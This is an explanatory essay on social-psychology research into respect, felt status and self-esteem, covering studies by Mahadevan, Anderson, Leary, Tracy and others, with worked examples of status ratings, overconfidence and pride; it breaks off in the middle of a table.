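Mahadevan and colleagues illustrate the difference between wealth and respect with two graduate students in the same department who have the same qualifications, income and occupation. Colleagues regard Student A as brilliant and take her seriously, but they consider Student B mediocre and dismiss him. The students differ in sociometric status but not in socioeconomic status, so if A has higher self-esteem than B, money and credentials cannot be the reason. People mostly mix with others of similar education and income,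 so this kind of difference is common.

In the example, respect means what the department thinks of a person, whereas in the studies it means what people believe others think of them. On one questionnaire, participants rated how much they agreed that they feel others respect and admire them, so the item concerns felt status.

The two meanings rank the students in the same order only if both students know where they stand. Suppose the department dismisses B but is too polite to show it, while A worries that her colleagues overrate her. B would then report more respect than A and be counted as having higher sociometric status. If B also had higher self-esteem, the result would appear to confirm that respect raises self-esteem, even though the department respects A more.

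The table shows where the measure of respect came from in each study, and what the experiments changed.

| Study | People analysed | Source of the respect measure | What the experiment changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, Study 1 | 80 | Peer ratings, self-ratings and leadership posts, averaged | No experiment |
| Anderson and colleagues, Study 2 | 315 | Self-ratings | No experiment |
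| Anderson and colleagues, Study 3 | 228 | Self-placement on a ladder | Perceived respect or perceived socioeconomic status |
| Anderson and colleagues, Study 4 | 116 | Self-ratings, taken twice | No experiment |
| Mahadevan and colleagues, Study 1 | 570 | Self-placement on ladders | No experiment |
| Mahadevan and colleagues, Study 2 | 552 | Self-report questionnaire | No experiment |
| Mahadevan and colleagues, Study 3 | 221 | Self-report questionnaire | Perceived socioeconomic status |
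| Mahadevan and colleagues, Study 4 | 144 | Self-report questionnaire | Perceived respect |
| Mahadevan and colleagues, Study 5 | 531 | Self-report questionnaire | Perceived respect |

Only one of the nine studies measured what other people thought of the participants. Its main analysis combined these peer ratings with self-ratings, so either could account for most of the link with well-being. The direct evidence is therefore about felt respect.

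This doesn't make the findings circular, because feeling respected by others is different from liking oneself. In participants' answers, felt respect correlated with self-esteem at 0.53 to 0.57, whereas the two self-esteem questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.92.

Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect other people's ratings. They explain that peer ratings require groups whose members know each other, and that such people tend to have similar incomes, which would have given respect an unfair advantage over wealth in the comparison. That is a good reason for the design, but self-reports are still not evidence of what others think.

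Their other reason is that earlier research found self-reports of status to be accurate. But even good accuracy leaves room for the problem if it is imperfect. If people's own ratings correlated with their peers' ratings at 0.7, the two would share about half their variation (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and the other half would include people's mistakes about their standing. Self-esteem could be related to the shared half, to those mistakes, or to both.

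The experiments provide better evidence about this than the correlations do. Writing about a colleague's respect for two minutes changed participants' self-esteem without changing how much the colleague respected them. A change in felt respect can therefore be enough to change how people feel about themselves, at least for a few minutes. Actual respect may still matter a great deal, because it is one of the main things that make people feel respected, but it can hardly affect the self-esteem of someone who never notices it in how others behave.

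The kind of regard that matters for self-esteem may also depend on the group. Mahadevan and colleagues suggest that in a men's prison, where rank depends on force and gang membership, self-esteem might be more closely tied to being feared than to being admired. They asked participants only about respect, admiration and importance, so their results cannot show whether a feared person such as the manager thinks well of himself because people give way to him or because he believes they admire him.

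To separate felt respect from actual respect, researchers would need to collect ratings from both the department and the students and analyse them separately. They could then compare students whom the department rates equally but who differ in how respected they feel, and students who feel equally respected but whom the department rates differently.

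## How accurately people judge their own standing

Researchers can check how accurately people judge their own standing in a group by comparing their self-ratings with the ratings the rest of the group gives them. Two lines of theory predict opposite results.

According to theories of positive illusions, people see themselves too favorably. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (2012) describes the usual explanation for one such illusion, the belief that one is better than others. People want to keep their self-esteem high, and biases in attention and memory help them do it. A man might remember the one meeting where colleagues praised his idea and forget the three where they talked over him. If people judge their status this way, most should overestimate it.

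Anderson, Srivastava, Beer, Spataro and Chatman made the opposite prediction in *Knowing your place*, their pair of studies from 2006. They argued that people who overestimate their status risk losing the group's acceptance. Because people want to belong, the researchers expected them to avoid overestimating their status and to see it as the group does.

### Separating inflation from generous rating

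Suppose Ana and her four colleagues take part in a round-robin study and rate each other's status from 1 to 7. Her colleagues give her 4, 5, 4 and 3, an average of 4, and she gives herself 6. Her self-rating is two points above their average, but we cannot tell whether she has inflated her status until we know how she rates other people. The table gives a full set of invented ratings for the group.

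| Rater | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev | Eve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 (herself) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 4 | – | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | – | 5 | 6 |
| Dev | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | 5 |
| Eve | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | – |

Ana gives her colleagues an average of 6, so by her own ratings she is in the middle of the group. Her colleagues also put her in the middle, level with Carla and Dev, above Ben and below Eve. Ana and her colleagues agree about where she stands, but she uses higher numbers than they do.

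The social relations model, which the 2006 studies used, corrects for such habits. It treats each rating as the sum of four parts:

rating = group average + rater effect + target effect + relationship effect

The rater effect is how high or low someone rates people in general. The target effect is how high or low people in general rate that person, so it measures peer-rated status. The relationship effect is what is left over, such as an extra point Ben might give Eve because they are old friends. With only one rating per pair, researchers cannot tell a relationship effect from a careless answer. In Ana's group, all the relationship effects are zero.

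A simple average of the ratings a person receives does not quite give the target effect. Ana averages 4, Carla 4.25 and Dev 4.5, although everyone who rates any two of them gives them the same score. Dev's average is higher than Ana's because it includes a generous 6 from Ana, while Ana's own average cannot include a rating from herself. For a group of five, the following formula removes this distortion:

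target effect = 16/15 × average received + 4/15 × average given − 4/3 × group average

The 20 ratings that group members gave each other average 4.4. Ana received an average of 4 and gave an average of 6, so her target effect is 4.27 + 1.60 − 5.87 = 0. Swapping the averages she gave and received in the formula gives her rater effect of 6.40 + 1.07 − 5.87 = 1.6. If she rated herself as generously as she rates others, and in line with the group's opinion of her, she would choose 4.4 + 1.6 + 0 = 6. She did choose 6, so she has not inflated her status.

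Suppose instead that Ana had given her colleagues ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5. The group average would then be 4, both of her effects would be zero, and we would expect her to rate herself 4. Her self-rating of 6 would now be two points too high, even though neither it nor her colleagues' opinion of her had changed.

### How the yardstick changes the answer

Anderson and Brion (2010), in *Overconfidence and the Attainment of Status in Groups*, describe three ways researchers have measured overly positive self-views. Research on positive illusions usually compares people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of others. Research on self-enhancement compares people's self-ratings with the ratings others give them. Research on overconfidence compares people's beliefs with an objective result, such as a test score.

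Neither of the first two methods works well on the invented group. Suppose Eve, a strict rater and the most respected of the five, gives herself a 4. The table compares the results for her and Ana.

| Measure of inflation | Ana | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating minus average rating given to others | 0 | +1.25 |
| Self-rating minus average rating received | +2 | −1.75 |
| Self-rating minus the rating expected from the social relations model | 0 | 0 |

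Both women judge their standing correctly. But the comparison with others makes Eve look conceited because she rightly thinks she stands above most of her colleagues. The comparison with the ratings each woman receives makes Eve look too modest because she is a strict rater, and makes Ana look conceited because she is a generous one.

This problem may help explain why earlier studies disagree about whether a flattering view of oneself is good for relationships. Anderson and Brion report that most studies of positive illusions found social benefits, while most studies of self-enhancement found social harms. They point out that people who think they are better than others may be right. Capable and popular people like Eve would therefore count as having positive illusions and also get on well with others. Under the self-enhancement method, people whom the group rates low are more likely to count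 as overrating themselves, and others may dislike some of them for unrelated reasons.

### Being right on average and being right about the order

Accuracy about status can mean two things. People have elevation accuracy if their ratings of their own status are, on average, neither too high nor too low. They have differential accuracy if those whom the group rates higher also rate themselves higher.

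Suppose three colleagues have peer-rated status of 3, 4 and 5, and we have corrected for their rating habits. If they rate themselves 5, 6 and 7, the order is perfect and the correlation is 1, but each self-rating is two points too high. If they rate themselves 5, 4 and 3, they are right on average, but the order is backwards and the correlation is −1.

To test the theory of positive illusions, researchers need more than a correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings. The average difference between the two ratings can also mislead, since one group member's large overestimate can cancel out another's large underestimate.

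People in the *Knowing your place* studies judged their own status accurately and, if anything, rated it too low, which is evidence against the idea that people routinely overestimate their status.

A bias toward modesty makes sense if a group punishes overestimates of status more than underestimates. Suppose a new committee member thinks her status is equally likely to be 4 or 5. She would lose 4 points of goodwill by acting like a 5 when she is a 4, but only 1 point of influence by acting like a 4 when she is a 5. Her average loss is 2 points if she acts like a 5 and half a point if she acts like a 4, so she should act like a 4, even though she will be too modest half the time.

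This calculation is about how she should act, though, and she could act modestly while privately thinking she was a 5. People may also report a lower status to researchers than they believe they have. The bias in the 2006 studies could therefore be in people's beliefs or only in their answers.

The 2006 studies also define status broadly, as prominence, respect and influence in the eyes of others. In the Lost on the Moon groups, people could have influence without much respect, so someone could rate her status accurately on this measure and still be wrong about whether anyone admires her. Anderson and Brion defend combining respect and influence because the two tend to go together in small task groups. Combining them is reasonable for groups without a boss, but it means the high accuracy in the 2006 studies may not extend to the manager of the building-supplies office.

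### What happens to people who overestimate their status

*Knowing your place* found that people who overestimated their status were less accepted by their groups. Anderson and Brion cite it with a 2008 paper by Anderson, Ames and Gosling, and summarise both as showing that groups disliked and ostracized people who rated their own status higher than others rated it.

These results support the theory that people judge their status accurately to avoid rejection, but part of the link could come from how researchers calculate inflation. Suppose Ben and Dev both rate themselves 5, and their group gives Dev a 5 and Ben a 3. Ben's inflation score is two points higher than Dev's only because the group thinks less of him. If people also tend to like those they respect, Ben will be less popular than Dev even if nobody minds his opinion of himself. A fairer test compares people whom the group rates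 equally but who rate themselves differently.

Rejection could also cause people to overestimate their status. Someone the group has begun to leave out hears less of what the others think and may still believe he has his old standing. To test whether overestimating leads to rejection or follows from it, researchers would need to measure people's self-ratings first and then see whether those who rated themselves too highly lost acceptance afterwards.

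Overestimates may also harm the group. When two members each believe they outrank the other, at least one is overestimating their own rank. Researchers studying interacting groups found that people in this situation contributed less and their groups performed considerably worse.

Such clashes can occur even when most people judge their standing accurately. Ana and Dev have the same status in the invented ratings. If each overestimated their own standing by only a tenth of a point, both would think they ranked above the other. These errors would hardly affect the group's correlation between self-ratings and peer ratings, but Ana and Dev might still argue about who should chair the meeting.

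### How overestimating one's ability can raise one's status

People can also overestimate their ability, and this seems to have the opposite effect on how others treat them. Anderson and Brion studied overplacement, which means ranking one's own ability too high relative to other people's. For example, a student has overplaced herself by 40 percentage points if she sincerely believes she performs better than 90 per cent of her class but actually performs better than 50 per cent.

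Earlier research found that confident people tend to gain status, but some of them were confident because they were good at the task. To find out whether unjustified confidence also helps, researchers have to compare people with the same ability but different opinions of it. If two students perform at the class average and one thinks she is near the top, any advantage in status she has over the other cannot come from greater ability.

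Anderson and Brion ran three studies. In the first, participants judged people's personality traits from photographs, which gave the researchers an objective measure of ability. Participants then estimated how well they had done relative to other students, and later worked on a task in pairs. The second study used the same task, but the researchers manipulated overconfidence to test whether it was the cause. The third followed teams that worked together for 15 weeks.

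In all three studies, overconfident people gained more status than people with an accurate view of their ability, because their partners or teammates mistakenly thought they were more competent. The effect lasted in the 15-week teams, so it was more than a good first impression.

Groups make this mistake because they cannot observe ability directly. According to Anderson and Brion, intelligence ratings correlate only modestly with test scores, even among people who know each other well. Group members rely instead on signs such as a loud voice, emphatic gestures and apparent ease with the task. A person who believes he is good at something is likely to show these signs whether or not he is right.

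Anderson and Brion continued this work with Moore and Kennedy in *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*, which reports six studies. The first three again found that overconfidence leads to higher status, in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups. The fourth used a lens analysis, which identifies the visible behaviour that observers use to judge a hidden quality. For example, if overconfident people speak more firmly, and observers rate firm speakers as more able, then firm speech is one way overconfidence earns status. The study found that overconfident people do behave in a recognisable way.

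In research published in 2013, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found that people still gave overconfident group members higher status even after receiving clear, objective information about those members' actual ability.

This result does not fit well with the explanation that overconfident people gain status only by seeming competent, since the information should have corrected that impression. Perhaps people like working with someone calm and decisive, or are slow to change their minds about someone they already respect. Groups that learn a person overestimated his ability do not seem to punish him as they punish people who overestimate their status. The consequences might be harsher when a mistake costs the group a lot of money or injures someone.

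Anderson and Brion suggest that highly competent teammates may be better at telling justified confidence from overconfidence. If so, someone whose overconfidence impressed beginners might gain less from it among experts.

### Why the two kinds of overestimate have different results

Other people can contradict a claim about status much more easily than a claim about ability. A committee may not know whether Tom is a good negotiator, so the members may believe him if he seems sure of it. But they know what they think of him, so if he acts as though they all admire him when they do not, they can see at once that he is wrong.

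The two beliefs also affect the group differently. If Tom thinks he is a good negotiator, he may offer to handle the call with the landlord, and the others may be glad that somebody will. If he thinks he is the most respected person on the committee, he may interrupt people, hand out jobs and expect the last word, and the others have to put up with this although they have not agreed to defer to him.

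This account fits both sets of results, but it is an inference from separate lines of research. To test it directly, researchers would need to measure both kinds of overestimate in the same people and groups. The two probably overlap, because someone who thinks he is the most capable person in a group may assume that the others think so too.

People's mistaken beliefs about their status sometimes come true. Suppose Tom wrongly thinks he is the best negotiator on the committee, and also wrongly thinks the others regard him as the best. His confident manner may persuade them within a few weeks. He is then still wrong about his ability but right about his status, though neither belief has changed. A researcher who measured his felt status only at the end would find it accurate and miss the earlier error.

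People can also misjudge their status even when they judge their ability accurately. Anderson and Brion cite a long line of research showing that task groups often base status on age, ethnicity, gender and physical attractiveness, even when these have nothing to do with ability at the task. An able woman who assumes that her colleagues have noticed her work and judged her fairly may therefore overestimate her status.

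### When people can tell where they stand

The best evidence that people know their standing comes from face-to-face groups. In a small team, a member can see whose suggestions the others take up, whom they ask for help and whom they interrupt. If she takes more authority than the others want her to have, somebody is likely to object, and she can adjust. Frequent contact also gives her many chances to notice if she has been too modest.

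The same person may know much less about her standing in a company of 2,000 people. Most of them have never met her, and she hears mainly from those who chose to get in touch. Her ten closest colleagues may think highly of her while the rest have no opinion, and if she treats the ten as typical, she will overestimate her reputation. The 2006 studies do not show how common this error is, because they covered only groups whose members dealt with each other directly.

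Research cited by Anderson and Brion found that people in high-status roles were viewed too favourably and received disproportionately positive feedback, which probably inflates their opinion of themselves. A supervisor may therefore learn little about what her staff think of her, even if she has more contact with them than almost anyone else does.

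## Self-esteem as a gauge of standing

Several theories treat self-esteem as something like a fuel gauge. On this view, it evolved because people did better when their opinion of themselves rose and fell with their standing among others and guided their actions. *Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (Mahadevan, Gregg and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two functions. Self-esteem has an indicative function if it tracks standing, as a gauge tracks the fuel in a tank, and an imperative function if it prompts people to act, as a low reading prompts a driver to refuel. The theories differ on which kind of standing self-esteem tracks and what people should do when it is low.

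### Four theories of what self-esteem is for

Jerome Barkow's dominance theory, from 1975 and 1980, starts with the drive for rank in other animals. High-ranking animals get better access to food and mates, so natural selection favours animals that take opportunities to rise in rank. Humans can also think about themselves, and Barkow proposed that our ancestors' drive to prevail over others became largely a drive to judge oneself better than others. He called that judgement self-esteem and thought people maintain it by earning approval and respect. Gregg, Sedikides and Pegler, in *Self-Esteem and Social Status*, point out that the theory is about prestige, despite its name. They add that most psychologists define self-esteem as a sense of having enough worth, which doesn't require feeling superior to anyone.

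Mark Leary and his colleagues published sociometer theory in 1995, originally proposing that self-esteem tracks social acceptance. In the distant past, people whose group rejected them lost shared food, protection and care when they were ill. A fall in self-esteem hurts, much as hunger does, and the pain prompts people to win back acceptance by being friendly and helpful. In a later version of the theory, self-esteem tracks relational value, which is how much other people value their relationship with us, for any reason.

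Mahadevan and colleagues introduced hierometer theory in 2016. They propose that self-esteem tracks status, meaning respect and admiration, and regulates how assertive people are. They compare social life to poker, where players raise with a good hand and fold with a poor one. High status is like a good hand because a respected person usually has resources or abilities that make winning more likely.

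Social rank theory, associated with Paul Gilbert, John Price and Leon Sloman, is mainly about emotions. When two animals compete, they often threaten each other until one gives way. According to the theory, an "involuntary defeat strategy" makes the likely loser give up before it gets hurt. People have this response too, although their defeats are often social. If the response stays active for too long, it can lead to depression and anxiety, often with shame. Self-esteem has a smaller part in the theory, as the nearest human equivalent of an animal's estimate of its chances in a contest.

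| Theory | What the gauge tracks | What a low reading leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance theory | Standing relative to others | Greater effort to gain rank |
| Sociometer theory | Acceptance, later relational value | Friendlier behaviour |
| Hierometer theory | Respect and admiration | Less assertive behaviour |
| Social rank theory | Rank of any kind | Low mood, anxiety, shame and submission |

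### Whether low status should make people more assertive

Suppose a team leader realises that her colleagues no longer respect her much. Dominance theory and hierometer theory both predict that her self-esteem will fall. Under dominance theory, she should push harder to regain her position, which Mahadevan and colleagues call compensation. Under hierometer theory, she should then back down more often, which they call consolidation because people's behaviour tends to preserve the status they already have. Social rank theory also predicts that she will back down.

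In the Hawk-Dove game, winning a fight is worth 4 points and losing one is worth −10. Someone who wins 80 per cent of her fights gains an average of 1.2 points per fight. Because yielding scores 0, a person should fight only if she expects to win at least 71 per cent of the time. If status is a good guide to the chance of winning, people with low status should usually yield.

This calculation assumes that winning is worth the same to everyone. If the prize is worth 12 points to someone who has almost nothing, she gains 1 point on average from a fight she has a 50% chance of losing, so she should fight. Compensation could therefore have been adaptive too, at least for people with little to lose.

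Mahadevan and colleagues tested the two predictions in online surveys of 626 and 680 adults, most of them in the United States. Participants rated statements such as "Most of the time I feel that people see me as an important person" for status and "like me as a person" for inclusion (being liked and accepted). They also described their self-esteem and how assertive and friendly they were. People who felt higher in status reported being more assertive, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.40 in the two surveys. Self-esteem also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.48 and 0.39. In a statistical model, self-esteem accounted for part of the link between status and assertiveness.

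These results fit consolidation better than compensation, but they would also appear if assertive people gain status, as the pushy students did in the Lost on the Moon groups. The results also may not count against Barkow's theory, because Mahadevan and colleagues say only that it "arguably" implies compensation.

The surveys also went against the original sociometer theory. If low self-esteem prompts people to try to win back acceptance, people with low self-esteem should be friendlier. Instead, they described themselves as slightly less friendly, and this link disappeared when the researchers accounted for depression or anxiety. In earlier experiments, excluded people showed more interest in making new friends but also became more hostile and less willing to help.

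The surveys measured people's usual status and behaviour, so they could have missed brief reactions. For example, people may fight to regain status they have just lost but stop competing after years of low status. A ten-day diary study of 415 people, published by Mahadevan and her co-authors in 2020, found that people were more assertive on days when their status was higher, which again suggests consolidation. But the order of events within a day is unclear, since speaking up in a morning meeting could make someone feel respected by the afternoon.

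Another way to test for compensation is to ask people how much status they want. Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, found that people who felt higher in status wanted status slightly more, whereas people who felt more included wanted inclusion slightly less. This fits consolidation for status and compensation for inclusion. However, the participants were almost certainly the same as in the second 2016 survey, so this isn't independent support. Both samples had 680 people, with the same number excluded for each reason.

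### Separating respect from acceptance

People who feel respected usually feel liked as well. In the 2016 surveys, the two correlated at about 0.64, so a link between status and self-esteem could be due to acceptance. To find out whether self-esteem follows status or acceptance, researchers have to vary the two separately.

Leary, Cottrell and Phillips (2001), in *Deconfounding the effects of dominance and social acceptance on self-esteem*, used false feedback to separate the two effects. They told participants in laboratory groups how many of the others had chosen them as a leader and how many as a fellow member. Each kind of feedback affected self-esteem independently of the other and, according to Gregg and colleagues, by about the same amount. The effects did not depend on how strongly participants said they usually react to being accepted or being dominant.

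In a third study, Leary and colleagues used questionnaires to ask participants about their lives outside the laboratory. Feeling accepted explained substantially more of the differences in self-esteem than feeling dominant did. Self-esteem was also related to how accepted participants felt by particular people in their lives, but not to how dominant they thought those people considered them.

This looks like good evidence for sociometer theory, but it is weaker evidence about respect than about dominance. The leader feedback in the experiments may have been closer to prestige, since group members defer freely to a leader they choose. In *Is Self-Regard a Sociometer or a Hierometer?*, Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) raise the further problem that a group's leader is also one of its members, so the feedback about leadership carried some information about acceptance.

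They designed two experiments to avoid this. In the first, 104 psychology students took a fake 90-item test, the Bradford-French Social Value Inventory, which supposedly predicted how much status and inclusion they would have in life. The researchers supported it with an invented journal article and a consent form with its own logo. Each student received a status score and an inclusion score, each randomly and separately set near either the 90th or the 35th percentile. A pilot study had shown that students would not believe a score below the 30th percentile.

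Students with a high status score read in their feedback that people would admire them and value their opinions, while those with a high inclusion score read that people would enjoy their company. Higher scores of either kind raised self-esteem, and a second experiment with 259 people gave similar results. Gregg and colleagues describe the two effects as roughly equal.

One weakness is that the test appeared to measure intelligence and emotional skill. A student who read that others might see her as "foolish or inept" may have lost self-esteem because she now thought she was foolish, regardless of what others would think. The feedback in the experiments by Leary and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it concerned the opinions of people the participants had just met. Both sets of experiments suggest that self-esteem follows respect as well as acceptance, and their weaknesses differ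 enough to make that conclusion fairly safe.

### Why narcissism follows status alone

The same researchers also measured narcissism as an ordinary personality trait, not a disorder. People high in narcissism have grand views of themselves, feel entitled to special treatment and tend to exploit others. The table shows how self-esteem and narcissism each correlated with felt status, controlling for felt inclusion, and with felt inclusion, controlling for felt status. The 2016 figures for self-esteem also control for narcissism, and vice versa.

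| Survey by Mahadevan and colleagues | People | Self-esteem and status | Self-esteem and inclusion | Narcissism and status | Narcissism and inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Study 1 | 626 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| 2016, Study 2 | 680 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.25 | −0.11 |
| 2018, Study 1 | 940 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2018, Study 2 | 627 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.22 |

Self-esteem was related to both felt status and felt inclusion in every survey. Narcissism was related to felt status, but people who felt more included were no more narcissistic than others with the same felt status, and in two of the surveys they were less narcissistic. The largest survey had participants from more than 60 countries. For the last survey, the researchers registered their predictions in advance and used different questionnaires for self-esteem and narcissism.

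Leary and a co-author earlier explained narcissism as a faulty sociometer, in which people believe that others like and accept them more than they really do. Mahadevan and colleagues think it may instead be a second working gauge, which tracks only status. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations, because participants reported their own status. If narcissists overestimate how much others admire them, narcissism will correlate with high felt status even if it is unrelated to actual status.

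Some of the link between narcissism and felt status may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. The narcissism questionnaire used in the 2018 survey of 940 people includes the item "I know that I am good because everybody keeps telling me so", which is very close to a statement about felt status. Mahadevan and colleagues checked each of their status items and found that no single one was responsible for the correlation, but that check doesn't rule out overlap from the narcissism items.

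The experiments are better evidence because they assigned scores to students at random. Higher status scores made students more narcissistic at that moment, while higher inclusion scores did not. Narcissism can therefore respond to news about status. Peer ratings would be needed to test whether narcissists' usual opinion of themselves also follows what others think of them.

### Shame, anxiety and daily changes

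Hierometer theory and social rank theory both predict that people with low status will back down, the first because of low self-esteem and the second because of painful emotion. *How Does Social Status Relate to Self-Esteem and Emotion?* (Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides, 2022) examined both in six studies with 1,719 people.

In the first two studies, people who felt higher in status had higher self-esteem and were less depressed, less anxious and less prone to shame, but no less prone to guilt. The researchers had predicted this difference because shame involves feeling inferior and wanting to hide, whereas guilt involves regretting a particular act and wanting to make amends. The guilt result suggests that people who feel low in status do not simply report more of every unpleasant feeling.

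The other four studies were experiments. In two, raising people's status increased their self-esteem and reduced depressed mood, anxiety and shame. In the other two, directly raising self-esteem also reduced these emotions. Mahadevan and colleagues conclude that status affects self-esteem first and the emotions afterwards.

This order is plausible, but the experiments did not test the opposite one, which would have required changing people's mood and seeing whether self-esteem changed. The researchers acknowledge that other experiments have found that mood affects self-esteem. They also cite longitudinal research in which self-esteem predicted later depression better than depression predicted later self-esteem, while self-esteem and anxiety predicted each other about equally well.

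*Daily fluctuations in social status, self-esteem, and clinically relevant emotions* (Sedikides and Gregg, 2023) reports a ten-day diary study of 345 people. Self-esteem again accounted for the links between status and depression, anxiety and shame. A diary study compares each person's good days with their own bad days, so the results can't come from cheerful people rating themselves highly on everything. They could still come from events that affect all the ratings at once. For example, a failed exam might make a student feel less respected, less worthwhile and more ashamed on the same evening.

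Evidence for social rank theory also has a measurement problem. In a 2000 study, Gilbert measured rank with two questionnaires, one about how people believe they compare with others and one about how submissively they behave. If submissive behaviour is part of the measure of rank, a study cannot use that measure to show that low rank makes people submissive.

### Whether respect is a kind of relational value

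Sociometer theorists can accept that self-esteem follows status. In the later version of their theory, self-esteem tracks relational value, and people often value a relationship with someone because they respect that person's abilities. Leary argued in 2005 that failure, embarrassment and being outperformed lower self-esteem because they could make others value us less. On this view, respect and liking are both sources of relational value, and hierometer theory describes only respect.

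Mahadevan and colleagues concede that their findings are compatible with this version, but object that it is vague, since almost anything that happens between people could affect relational value. The original theory made a definite prediction about acceptance, so researchers could find that acceptance was only part of the explanation. The later version would have fitted equally well if self-esteem had followed only respect or only liking. It also doesn't predict that narcissism will follow status alone.

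People can respect someone without placing relational value on him. A chess player, for example, may greatly respect her rival but place no value on having him around, and even wish he would retire. If learning of her respect raises his self-esteem even when he knows she wants him gone, his self-esteem is following respect that brings no relational value from her. Sociometer theorists could reply that he expects other people to value him for the same skill, so an experiment would need to keep her opinion hidden from everyone but him.

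### What false feedback shows

If self-esteem is a gauge of standing, a person must have some standing that doesn't depend on how they feel about themselves. A fuel gauge, for comparison, can be wrong only because the tank holds a certain amount of fuel whatever the needle shows.

The false-feedback experiments seem to conflict with the idea that self-esteem measures standing, because self-esteem changed when standing did not. The students who took the Bradford-French test had the same reputation afterwards as before, yet their self-esteem depended on which score they received. Similarly, in a 1970 experiment, job candidates had higher self-esteem after encountering a shabbily dressed rival than after a smartly dressed one, although nobody had yet formed a new opinion of the candidates.

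These experiments, like those in which people wrote about being respected, show that self-esteem responds to beliefs about standing. Actual standing can affect it only through signs that people notice. A fuel gauge also works indirectly, through a float that rests on the fuel. If a mechanic lifts the float in an empty tank, the needle moves to full. It is still a fuel gauge, because the float normally rises and falls with the fuel and the makers installed it for that reason.

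Evolution can produce a similar arrangement without a maker. Our taste for sweetness probably evolved because sweet foods usually provided energy, although artificial sweeteners provide little or none. Self-esteem could have evolved in the same way to track how much others actually respect a person. Their respect might make a rival back down or bring her food when she is ill, but her belief that they respect her does not. If people's beliefs about how much others respected them were usually right, those whose self-esteem followed these beliefs would have chosen their contests better and had more surviving children.

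For this explanation to work, people must have been reasonably good at judging their standing, and they must have benefited from acting on those judgements. The accuracy researchers have found in face-to-face groups supports the first condition. The second is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what happened to our ancestors. False feedback would also change self-esteem if self-esteem had no evolved function. According to self-determination theory, for example, self-regard serves no specific purpose and simply reflects whether a person's social environment meets their basic needs.

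Studies with peer ratings come closer than the feedback experiments to testing whether self-esteem follows actual regard, because the other people's opinions were real. Gregg and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which high-school students whose peers rated them higher on respect, prominence and influence had higher self-esteem, even after the researcher controlled for how likable their peers found them. Mahadevan and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which being liked by classmates predicted students' later self-esteem, but self-esteem did not predict being liked later.

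Self-esteem should correlate less strongly with peer ratings than with felt status. Suppose felt status correlates with peer-rated status at 0.7 and with self-esteem at 0.6. If peers' opinions affect self-esteem only through what people believe those opinions to be, peer-rated status should correlate with self-esteem at about 0.42 (0.7 × 0.6). A weaker correlation with peer ratings is therefore not evidence against the idea that self-esteem tracks standing through people's beliefs about it.

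Applying the gauge view, a blog post from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) advises parents and teachers to help children become people whom others value, and to let them know that others do value them, instead of trying to raise their self-esteem. Praise alone might raise a child's self-esteem for a while, but it wouldn't make classmates want to spend time with her.

A wrong belief about respect can lead to behaviour that works. The manager of the building-supplies office thinks his staff admire him, so his self-esteem is probably high, and hierometer theory predicts he will be assertive. He usually gets his way because he controls their wages. Gregg and colleagues allow for such cases when they suggest that, in a hierarchy based on dominance, being feared and obeyed is also a good sign that a person can win contests. But if the manager's uncle sold the company and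 the new owner took away his control over pay, the manager might go on believing people admired him and start arguments he could no longer win.

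## Pride and its relation to rank

Tracy, Mercadante and Hohm (2023), in *Pride*, group pride with shame and guilt as a self-conscious emotion, because people can feel it only if they evaluate themselves. To be proud, people have to think that they caused a success and that it matters to the kind of person they are or want to be. A woman who wins the lottery may be overjoyed, but she won't be proud unless she credits herself with picking the right numbers. If she wins a race, she will probably feel both.

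This definition does not mention rank or anyone else's opinion. Many psychologists nevertheless think pride evolved to help people gain rank, and some think each kind of rank has its own kind of pride.

### Authentic and hubristic pride

Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins divided pride into two kinds in 2007. They first asked people to list words related to pride. The words formed two clusters of meaning, one including "accomplished" and "confident" and the other including "arrogant" and "conceited". The researchers then asked people to rate how well the words described their feelings, either during a particular experience of pride or in general. A factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together, produced the same two groups, and people's scores on one were only weakly related to their scores on the other.

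Tracy and Robins distinguished authentic pride, marked by feelings of accomplishment and confidence, from hubristic pride, marked by arrogance and a sense of superiority. Their scales measure each kind with seven statements. The University of Bamberg's *Items of the English and German Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scale* includes "I feel productive" and "I feel successful" for authentic pride, and "I feel smug" and "I feel stuck-up" for hubristic pride.

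Tracy and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out two alternative explanations for the two groups of pride words, namely that they differ simply in how pleasant the words are or in how energetic the feelings are. Penn State's *Pride*, a textbook chapter, lists both among several rival explanations. Other researchers have found the same two groups in China and South Korea, including when local participants supplied the words.

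People who often feel authentic pride tend to be agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, with high self-esteem, while those who often feel hubristic pride tend to be less agreeable, less conscientious and more prone to shame. Dickens and Robins (2020), in *Pride: A Meta-Analytic Project*, combined many studies and found much the same contrast. SPSP points out in a summary that these are only correlations and don't settle whether the scales measure what they are meant to.

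Tracy and Robins also proposed that the two kinds of pride have different causes. They expected a student who thinks she did well because she studied hard to feel authentic pride, because effort is temporary and under her control. If she credits her brilliance instead, they expected her to feel hubristic pride, because brilliance is lasting and applies to everything she does.

### Which kind of pride goes with which kind of rank

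*Pride, personality, and the evolutionary foundations of human social status* (Cheng, Tracy and Henrich, 2010) proposed that authentic pride helps people gain prestige and hubristic pride helps them gain dominance. People who enjoy a sense of accomplishment will work for more of it and become worth learning from, while those who feel superior to others may find it easier to bully them.

In the first study, 191 undergraduates filled in an online questionnaire about their usual levels of both kinds of pride and about their own dominance and prestige. The second study covered 91 men who had been on one of four university sports teams for at least four months. Each man reported his own pride and rated the dominance and prestige of five randomly chosen teammates.

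| Study in the 2010 paper | Type of pride | Dominance | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
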